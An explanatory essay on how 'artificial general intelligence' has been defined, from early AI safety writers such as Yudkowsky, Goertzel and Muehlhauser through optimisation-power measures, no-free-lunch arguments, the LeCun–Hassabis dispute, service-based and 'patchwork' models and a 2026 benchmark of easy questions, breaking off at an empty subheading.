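# How "general intelligence" is defined as a target for building AI systems

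## The early AI safety writers and what they needed a definition for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that can solve problems or reach goals in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. People often add that it should do this about as well as a human. From about 2000, a small group of writers both warned about such a system and hoped to build one, and critics kept objecting that nobody had defined it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *What is AGI?* (2013) that one of the most common objections he heard was "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it." He thought that people often do useful work on things they cannot yet define precisely, though he granted that they need some idea of what they are talking about.

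The complaint still applies. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Most of the early definitions came from people who knew one another and argued in public, largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is the point after which machines smarter than people would make the future unpredictable. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought its annual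 conference (MIRI, 2013).

Much of the early discussion took place on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to February 2000. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and his posts there became the basis for a second site, LessWrong. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who advised the institute, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to build general intelligence and brought together others who wanted to build it too. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

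### The term and the contrast with narrow AI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that self-copying factories and automated armies would push rival states into an arms race that no state could safely join late. He argued that people had limited the pace of weapons production in the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and balk at pointless wars, and that "a general replacement for the human brain" would remove that limit. He defined advanced AGI as machines that at least roughly match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used almost anywhere industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

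AI researchers took no notice, and the phrase reached them separately. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title *Real AI*. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls deciding that this title was too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book seems to have carried both names for a while, since the Foresight Institute's notice of one of its chapters, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, lists it as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. It came out in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after he began using the term.

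A rival term, "strong AI", already existed, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it. Goertzel objected to it because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is a disparaging name for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, and because philosophers already knew "strong AI" as John Searle's name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists infer from the way people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together.

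Goertzel preferred the new name to the others but did not think it was good. He wrote that no real system will be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, thus conceded a fair part of the objection that Muehlhauser kept hearing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes AGI as a term of technical papers whose meaning has since slipped, but the early history makes it doubtful that the term ever had a firm meaning.

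The term did mark a fairly clear contrast with narrow AI, meaning a system competent only in the domain its makers built it for. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions from 1947 to 2025, reproduces a passage from Goertzel's book that lists programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars as examples of narrow AI. An AGI would solve many kinds of complex problems in many contexts, and would learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was made.

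Muehlhauser considered whether enough narrow programs would add up to a general one. He imagined a team combining the best available algorithms into a "Kludge AI" that is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He noticed that this description also fits a person reasonably well, so counting skills will not distinguish the two. For him, the difference was that the Kludge AI would not necessarily cope with a more or less arbitrary problem in a more or less arbitrary setting, or apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

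### Agents, environments and preference orderings

In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Most of the other definitions share this vocabulary. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Its environment is everything outside it that it can affect or that can affect it. A goal is an outcome the agent acts to bring about, and a preference ordering is a ranking of all possible outcomes, from worse to better, for that agent.

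Judging how successfully an agent acted requires first choosing whose preference ordering, or ranking of the possible outcomes, to judge by. Suppose a woman can cycle to work on a rainy morning or wait for a bus. She is the agent, and the road, the rain and the bus company are her environment. Her goal is to be on time, which only divides the outcomes into two groups. Her preference ordering ranks them all: on time and dry is best, followed by on time and wet, late and dry, and late and wet. Her colleague has a new suit and would rather be late and dry than on time and wet. If both cycle and arrive on time but soaked, she has done well and he has done badly, even though they took the same actions in the same environment.

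A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. Suppose that cycling is sure to get her there on time and wet, while the bus has an even chance of getting her there on time and dry or late and dry. The bus might turn out better or worse than cycling, and she needs numbers for how much she values each outcome to decide whether to risk it. If she values being on time and dry at 10, on time and wet at 8, and late and dry at 3, the bus has an average value of 6.5 (half of 10 plus half of 3) and cycling has a value of 8, so she should cycle. If she minds the rain more and values being on time and wet at only 5, she should take the bus, although her ranking has not changed.

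*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) dates AI safety writers' shift towards this picture of a machine as a rational agent that maximises expected value to the 2000s. It also points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously choose in this way, so maximising cannot be a requirement for human-level intelligence. It is safer to treat "agent" as a way of modelling a system's behaviour, which implies nothing about what the system feels or whether its designers wrote a list of preferences into it.

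### Four kinds of definition

Flying can be defined in several ways. A structural definition describes the mechanism: wings that push air downwards, and muscles or an engine to drive them. An engineer can start from that, but it leaves out balloons. A functional definition covers anything that stays up in the air and travels through it, by any means. It includes balloons but gives the engineer nothing to start from. An operational definition sets a test that anyone with a stopwatch and a map can apply, such as rising from a level field, staying up for a minute and landing a kilometre away. An extensional definition gives examples, such as a sparrow, a bat and a bumblebee, and covers "things like those". Children learn the word in roughly this way, but it leaves unclear whether flying fish count.

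Writers on AGI have defined intelligence by structure, by function and by extension. Yudkowsky's chapter for Goertzel's book took the structural approach, and his notice for it described intelligence as a "complex supersystem of interdependent, internally specialized subsystems". Goertzel's favourite phrase, which Muehlhauser quotes, defines intelligence functionally, as achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. Anyone who points at human beings and asks for a machine that can do what they do is defining intelligence by extension.

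An operational definition of general intelligence specifies a test that a machine must pass. In the coffee test, proposed by Goertzel and others, a robot must go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee there. The test is concrete, but researchers have been wrong before about what passing such a test would show. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess programs later overtook every human player, but they could do nothing except play chess.

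Newell's group had seen the loophole, adding that there might be a trick that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, very effective and perhaps simple, but quite unlike the original. Muehlhauser thought self-driving cars were a second case. Had he been writing in the 1960s, he might have taken one as proof of general intelligence, but Google built its car with what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance. He offered his own preferred test as a stopgap and expected to replace it within twenty years.

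Gubrud's definition combines different kinds of condition. Matching the brain in complexity is a structural condition, reasoning with general knowledge is a functional one, and replacing people throughout industry and war is close to a test. A machine might meet the last condition without the first, since one much simpler than a brain might still run a mine or plan a battle. Gubrud's argument needed the last condition, and he wrote that what mattered was whether such systems could replace human brains in those tasks.

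### What the definition was for

An aircraft builder, a safety inspector and a legislator may all ask what an aircraft is, and an answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others. The builder wants to know what to make and why it should work. The inspector needs a specification exact enough to check a design against, such as the load a wing must bear without breaking. The legislator needs a rule that a court can apply to disputed cases. The rule can be crude, such as a weight limit for drones, if it covers most of the dangerous ones and is hard to evade.

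People wanted a definition of AGI for three purposes: to guide a builder, to let someone check that a system is safe, and to let a rule apply to it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* argues that talking about AGI, testing for it and managing its possibility all require a clearer understanding of what the term describes. They probably do, but one definition need not suit every purpose. The coffee test, for example, might work well in a rule, while a safety inspector would learn very little from it, because a robot's success at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't show how it would behave in a hospital. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the underlying point in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), where they wrote that an AGI operating across many novel contexts that nobody can predict is a qualitatively different class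 of problem from a program with one fixed domain. Gubrud was already calling for arms control with verification in 1997, which would need a definition because inspectors can verify a limit only on something the treaty identifies.

The Singularity Institute initially set out to build advanced AI itself. When it announced its charitable status in April 2001, it gave its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. This was to become the first AI beyond the human level. From 2000 to 2006, the institute's tax filings stated its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humanity. In July 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language for this project, but cancelled it in 2003. For people at the institute, a definition of general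 intelligence described both what they feared and what they meant to build, so a mistake in the definition could lead them to try to build the wrong system.

Yudkowsky lost confidence in the plan in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote of his earlier designs that he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and fire it at his own head. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he positively knew it was safe. He had not given up on building an AGI, though, and he complained that AI researchers had no category for someone who intends to build one, admits to not knowing how, and is working on the missing piece.

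Legg answered in the comments that the strategy was risky. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably overlook something important. He also thought safety would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so the careful party would be unlikely to finish first. Burden and colleagues find no clear date when the institute shifted from building advanced AI to working on the safety problems such AI would pose. By the time it became MIRI, its stated mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create it.

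## What makes an intelligence general

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* describes what Yudkowsky thought a general mind had to contain. He wrote it as a chapter for Goertzel's book while the Singularity Institute still planned to build a seed AI itself. He circulated a draft in 2002, and the published chapter is dated 2007.

Yudkowsky thought that the differences between people, from which psychologists infer the *g* factor, were the wrong thing to study. An eye needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. If five separate genes made these parts, and each gene occurred in only a fifth of the population, one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Machinery with many interlocking parts must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between its members are small by comparison. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to explain the machinery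 that separates a human from an amoeba, and to focus less on what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

### Interdependent parts on five levels

On his account, an intelligence is a system of interdependent parts, each specialised for some internal job. He compared them to the heart, which has no particular connection with hunting but supplies oxygen to the rest of the body. Losing it would kill a hunter rather than just slow him down.

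Yudkowsky arranged the parts of general intelligence on five levels. The lowest is code or, in a person, neurons. The second is the sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing, which evolution largely wired in and which a programmer might write directly. Concepts, such as "red" or "light bulb", are reusable patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and stores. Thoughts are arrangements of concepts made for one occasion, much as a sentence is an arrangement of words. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts used to explain, predict, plan or design something in pursuit of a goal.

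To show how much work goes into combining just two concepts, he asked his readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and he guessed at the steps that produced it. First, some process picked out shape, rather than colour or line width, as the part of "triangular" to apply. A flat triangle clashed with a solid bulb, so a pyramid replaced it. The sharp edges of a glass pyramid might cut someone, so they became smooth. All this took him less than a second, and he could observe almost none of it. Many AI programs, by contrast, stored concepts as bare labels with nothing inside. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence for his theory.

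Yudkowsky thought that AI had been harmed most by attempts to build a high level without the levels beneath it. He compared this to engineers who do not know how a computer adds, and so store every sum as a separate fact, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. For 32-bit numbers, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries (2³² possible first numbers times 2³² possible second ones), while a circuit that works on the digits needs none. He suspected that AI's trouble with common sense, where a program seems to need an endless list of special cases, often had the same cause. He did not prove this, and he admitted that the comparison was a little unfair.

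### Generic methods and general minds

Yudkowsky called the search for one simple principle behind intelligence "physics envy". Physicists win prizes for finding a simple law underneath complicated phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had spent fifty years hoping to do the same with a single idea such as deduction or parallel processing. But they already knew the bottom layer of an AI, which is ones and zeroes, and knowing this helps someone build an AI about as much as knowing that bicycles consist of atoms helps someone build a bicycle. Yudkowsky was also surprised that almost nobody had reused the technique behind EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. The field seemed to have treated the technique as a failed theory of intelligence, and so wasted what might have been a useful part of an AI.

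Researchers could apply neural networks to nearly anything, but Yudkowsky argued that this did not make the networks general. "Genericity is not the same as generality", he wrote. He conceded that neural networks were "generically intelligent", since a network can learn any task that it can approach through small improvements, given enough computing power. For example, one network might learn to read handwriting while another, trained in the same way, learned to grade apples. The training method is generic because it suits many problems, but neither network is general, because each can do only the task it learned.

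Yudkowsky's alternative was to look for abilities that support other abilities. He pictured a mind as having an "ability surface", an idea he credited to the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, with hills where the mind is good at something and low ground where it is not. Most abilities, such as juggling, do little to improve others, but someone who learns to read will probably get better at cooking, gardening and contract law, because reading makes all of them easier to learn. Yudkowsky thought that a peak in learning or self-improvement would similarly lift much of the surface, and he compared such abilities to the central squares of a chessboard. This seems to be the most useful idea in the chapter, because it describes what a general ability does without requiring any particular mechanism to produce it.

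Yudkowsky withdrew part of the chapter four years later in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a mailing-list reply to Eric Baum, who had written a book on the nature of thought. He said that he no longer called a process complex unless he knew specifically how it was complex, because the word ruled nothing out. He argued that someone who hears that intelligence is "an emergent product of neurons firing" expects to observe exactly the same things as someone who hears that it is "a magical product" of neurons firing, and that "complex" is no more informative. He now regarded the things he did not understand as just that, rather than as "rich and deep and complex".

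He called it "the right mistake to make at the time", because believing that intelligence was complicated had led him to study many subjects. He still thought the chapter was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. The retraction leaves the specific claims in place, including the five levels and the warning about lookup tables, because they are falsifiable. It removes the general claim that a mind must be complicated, and without that claim physics envy is much less obviously a mistake.

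### Bees, beavers and the Kludge AI

Yudkowsky later used animals to show how to recognise generality from the outside, which a list of internal parts does little to help with. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human engineer can watch both, see how they do it, and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky grouped Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver because it worked only in the one domain its makers had optimised it for.

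It matters that the engineer combines the two skills. An animal bred to have both instincts would build hives in trees and dams in rivers. It would have more skills than either parent, but there is no reason to think it would ever invent the honeycomb dam, or a third kind of structure that neither parent built.

The Kludge AI in Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI is a software version of this animal. He had in mind the "combination hypothesis" described by Alfred Spector, then head of research at Google, on which a store of facts, language parsing, neural networks and constant feedback from people would together become intelligent. Muehlhauser granted that the Kludge AI would resemble humans in more than its patchy skills. With more hardware, it would improve in many domains at once, so its scores would probably show the kind of correlations from which psychologists infer *g*.

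Muehlhauser denied that the Kludge AI, a system of separate programs joined together, was general, because it might not handle new problems or transfer what it learned. Correlated performance across tasks would not contradict him. A faster computer would improve the system's chess program, translator and route planner together, even if nothing the chess program learned ever reached the translator. A machine could therefore have something like a *g* factor without any transfer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the psychologists' measure to AI. Muehlhauser did write that the Kludge AI would not "(yet)" have general intelligence, and he did not argue that joining programs together could never produce it.

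### The no-free-lunch theorems

One mathematical argument that no mind could be general rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show, roughly, that no method of learning or searching does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally.

Whether one prediction rule works better than another depends on the environment, not on the rules alone. Suppose a machine prints three digits, each 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two and has to guess the third. Guessing that the second digit will repeat is right for four of the eight possible strings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and guessing that it will change is right for the other four. If all eight strings are equally likely, both rules are right 50% of the time, and so is any other rule. But if 000 and 111 each appear 35% of the time and the other six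 strings appear 5% of the time each, guessing a repeat is right 80% of the time and guessing a change is right 20% of the time.

Yudkowsky accepted the theorems but replied that the vast majority of possible universes are featureless heat baths with nothing to learn, and that humans do not live in one. The domain humans operate in is roughly "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", where low entropy means, more or less, that things are ordered. This domain is far broader than the savanna where our ancestors lived, but it is still only a tiny part of what is mathematically possible. Yudkowsky had already included this restriction in 2002, when he described general intelligence as competence with the general regularities of our low-entropy universe.

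This reply seems right, but it makes "general" mean general over some class of worlds, and Yudkowsky did not say exactly which class. He thought he could describe it more exactly if he could write out a person's prior (the expectations a mind has before it sees any evidence), which nobody can do. Two people can therefore accept the theorems, agree about everything a machine can do, and still disagree about whether it handles a wide enough class of problems to be called general.

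### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had roughly this disagreement in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

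LeCun has supported his view with a calculation about the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into two classes. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these sortings. The calculation is sound, but it counts every sorting equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. Almost all of the sortings follow no rule shorter than a complete list of the patterns, and failing to learn them seems a poor reason to deny that a mind is general.

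Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain is general "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis argued that brains and large AI models approximate one and so could learn anything computable. This standard is too low. An ordinary computer running a chess program also approximates a Turing machine and could run any other program, but the chess program can still only play chess. A general intelligence also has to find the right program for the task, as the engineer at the beaver's dam does.

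A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argued that even if brains were Turing machines, real brains have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They denied that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, since an ordinary programmer can now write a program that plays much better. Hassabis had already commented on the same example, saying it was amazing that humans invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

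Carlsen's defeats show that humans are not very good at chess, but humans also invented the game, which shows that they can enter domains evolution never prepared them for. The generality that separates the engineer from the beaver is this ability to enter new domains, so weakness at chess does not count against it. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to using human performance as the standard of generality, because a list of human abilities leaves out useful ones, such as echolocation, that other animals have.

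They proposed replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Although the proposal rejects generality, it arguably requires more of it than most definitions of AGI do. Their measure is also close to the peak in learning on Yudkowsky's ability surface. They admitted that they had not defined which tasks are useful enough to count.

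Even researchers who agree on what "general" means can disagree about whether one system should do many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argued that a system with finite energy does worse at each task the more tasks it takes on, so the same machine should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Their main evidence was AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. The argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Someone who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, carpentry and physics without learning it again for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledged that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and that it can harm performance when they compete for the same capacity. No theorem establishes which effect will be larger for the tasks people care about, so researchers have to train the systems and test them.

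### General capability from many separate services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether a single general agent was needed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some kind of task, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The reference entry *Comprehensive AI services* describes agency as optional in this model, meaning that some services might be agents but progress would not depend on them.

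Drexler's model may resemble the Kludge AI, but it can also create new services because, as he pointed out, research and development is itself a set of tasks that people can automate. For example, a fixed set of programs would fail to translate a language for which no translation service exists. In Drexler's model, one service might collect recordings, another train a model on them and a third test the result, which would add a translator for that language to the collection. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

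Yudkowsky denied in 2002 that anyone could match general intelligence by writing a separate subsystem for every kind of problem. That objection works against a fixed set of subsystems, but it is much weaker against a set that extends itself. Still, the services that develop other services have to deal with problems nobody foresaw, so they need the ability that the Kludge AI lacked. Drexler's proposal therefore requires generality, but locates it in the process that makes the services. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that an ability to learn and improve raises all the others. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether this ability has to be part of one agent with its own goals.

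General intelligence may not have to belong to a single system. A large company can design and build an airliner, although nobody who works there could do it alone, and nothing in a functional definition excludes the company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers this possibility for AI under the name "patchwork AGI", in which general capability emerges from a network of agents with complementary skills. For example, several agents together might produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Patchwork AGI depends on shared protocols for exchanging requests and results, and on a low cost of using agents. If the cost stays high, the network stays sparse and the general capability comes later.

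Getting specialised parts to work together is hard. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models teams whose members each have one skill, such as writing or coding, and shows that a team can have "mosaic intelligence" beyond that of any member. But the paper also reports that when OpenAI researchers ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, training easily got stuck with the agents working independently instead of dividing the labour. So a collection of capable parts may not behave as a general system until something coordinates them, which supports Yudkowsky's insistence on interdependence.

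### One training method and uneven abilities

Developers built the strongest AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks, one of Yudkowsky's generic tools, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then training them further. The writing covers a vast range of subjects, so a network that predicts it well has to learn something about law, chemistry and chess. Unlike the design Yudkowsky described, this approach did not require anyone to build a memory organ or a store of concepts by hand.

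Yudkowsky was right that a generic method is not the same thing as a general mind, but he was wrong, or at least much too pessimistic, about whether such a method could produce a fairly general mind. In 2002 he repeated a comparison by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who likened a program that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Early language models learned in more or less this way, from a very large amount of text, and it worked far better than the comparison would suggest. The result fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on the designer's knowledge of a domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson even though they want specialised systems.

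A defender of Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter could reply that AI systems do have specialised parts, but that training produced them. Goldfeder and colleagues point to models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and take this as a sign that apparently general systems work best through internal specialisation. This supports the idea of a mind with many parts, but not Yudkowsky's five levels or his view that designers would have to plan the parts in advance.

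The resulting models are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) notes that AI systems have contributed formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It then tests how often the same kinds of model fail at things most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

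Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, made up of text or text with images, that cover 20 basic skills. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes 136 families of prompts, each with one original question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues wrote each original question to test one skill. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, easy without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

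Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

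Part of that gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam also presumably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because some model had already failed each original question. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than it did with text and symbols.

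These results fit the ability surface better than the rival pictures. A Kludge AI should have whole areas in which it never succeeds, but the best models had none in this exam, only areas where they were unreliable. The cluster of errors in vision fits Yudkowsky's five levels only in that it suggests a weak part that deliberation cannot replace. He put the senses underneath concepts and thoughts, and a mind built that way should not be able to help prove theorems while it miscounts mugs. The exam is less informative about the beaver's problem, because every prompt is a single question with a single answer, and a model never has to watch something unfamiliar and work out how it is done.

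## Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation

In September and October 2008, Yudkowsky gave a second account of intelligence, defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition covered only what a mind achieves, whereas his 2002 chapter had listed the parts of a mind.

Yudkowsky started with optimisation alone, in *Optimization* (2008), because he thought it was enough for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. A machine could wipe out humanity whether or not people considered it really intelligent. He then added breadth and efficiency to distinguish intelligence from raw optimisation power.

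### Optimisation power in bits

To optimise is to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a vehicle, and most of the vehicles would be worse than a Corolla. The Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still hit a very small target.

To measure this, one ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preference ordering and counts those at least as good as the outcome it achieved, including that outcome itself:

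optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a cyclist passes ten blocks on her way to work and can go round each on the left or the right. She ranks the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes by travel time and takes the fourth fastest. Four routes are at least as fast as hers, so she has exerted log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimisation. Someone who tossed a coin at every block would do as well about one morning in 256. The fastest route scores 10 bits and the slowest scores 0. If her colleague takes the same route but ranks routes by scenery, and this one comes 512th on his list, he has exerted 1 bit.

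Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one chance in a million. Scores for independent problems add up, so two such mornings give the cyclist 16 bits. One commenter found this odd, because a robot that solves the same puzzle twice seems to become twice as powerful. He suggested distinguishing the bits a system exerts on one occasion from the average it would exert over many.

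An observer usually has to guess the preference ordering. Hanson pointed out that, without some limit on which preferences are plausible, any behaviour looks like the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky's answer, developed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), was that assuming a goal has to shorten the description of what happens. If 30 coin tosses give a jumbled string, a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits, but describing its goal takes as long as describing the string, so assuming the goal doesn't shorten the description. Someone playing Deep Blue, however, can predict from its goal that it will win, without being able to predict its moves.

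### Breadth and efficiency

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, which was powerful only at chess. Yudkowsky noted that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could have kicked the computer off the table if nobody had held him to the rules. The kick would have taken far less optimisation than winning the game, but Deep Blue could neither foresee it nor resist it. The requirement also excludes the tiger, as it does the bee and the beaver. A tiger will chase a man who runs and wait under the tree he climbs, but it cannot learn about the poisoned meat he might bring when he comes back.

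Evolution has both power and breadth. It produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which are tiny targets in very different domains. But it found them by trying out variants on living creatures. Yudkowsky estimated that this took 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and thought that human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. Engineers can reject a whole class of designs by reasoning about what they have in common, without building any of them. He therefore considered evolution unbelievably stupid by human standards. One objection is that evolution can't be so stupid if it built humans. Yudkowsky replied that Deep Blue's programmers built a superhuman chess player without being superhuman at chess themselves.

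Measuring efficiency also prevents wealth from counting as intelligence. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Muehlhauser (2011) imagined that Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars. He would be able to achieve many more goals in many more settings, but he doubted that anyone would call him more intelligent. He therefore divided optimisation power by the resources used, as Yudkowsky had proposed. Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in the comments, pointed out that without some such correction, the best method is usually exhaustive search, or trying every possibility in turn.

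Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He disagreed because these figures measure the resources a system uses rather than what it achieves.

### The criteria for a definition

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets out the criteria Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence to meet. Most of them count against at least one familiar alternative definition.

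| A good definition should | This counts against |
|---|---|
| Separate what intelligence does from the form it takes | The Turing test, which a machine passes by being indistinguishable from a person |
| Give a quantity | A bare verdict of "intelligent" or "not intelligent" |
| Avoid using humans as the yardstick | IQ tests |
| Compare agents with different goals | The average utility an agent achieves |
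| Work from observation | Measures that assume the agent's goals in advance |
| Allow creative shortcuts | Skill at one game, such as chess |
| Stay close to the impressive things humans do | Measures that give high scores to something unable to build a wooden wagon |

He explained several of these by analogy with flight. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this does not help anyone build an aeroplane. The concept of lift does help, because an engineer can calculate how much more lift a machine needs to leave the ground. An IQ test for machines would be like a "Fly-Q" test that the Wright brothers had standardised on the average pigeon.

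Average utility fails because the numbers that represent an agent's preferences have no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so an average of 40 for one agent and 8 for another can't be used to tell which did better. Counting outcomes avoids this problem because it uses only their order. It also allows shortcuts. A shortcut such as removing the opponent's queen by hand is illegal in chess, but in most of life a move that nobody had thought of counts as creative.

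Yudkowsky would also have liked a test that people could run, but he gave this up, writing, "You can't actually measure optimization power on any real-world problem". He compared his definition to the rules for revising beliefs by probability and for maximising expected utility, which nobody can follow exactly outside small problems but which still give programmers a standard for their methods to approximate. The comparison holds for optimisation power, because the formula specifies what someone with unlimited time would calculate, but not for breadth, because Yudkowsky never specified which domains to include or how to combine their scores.

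### Easy problems with high scores

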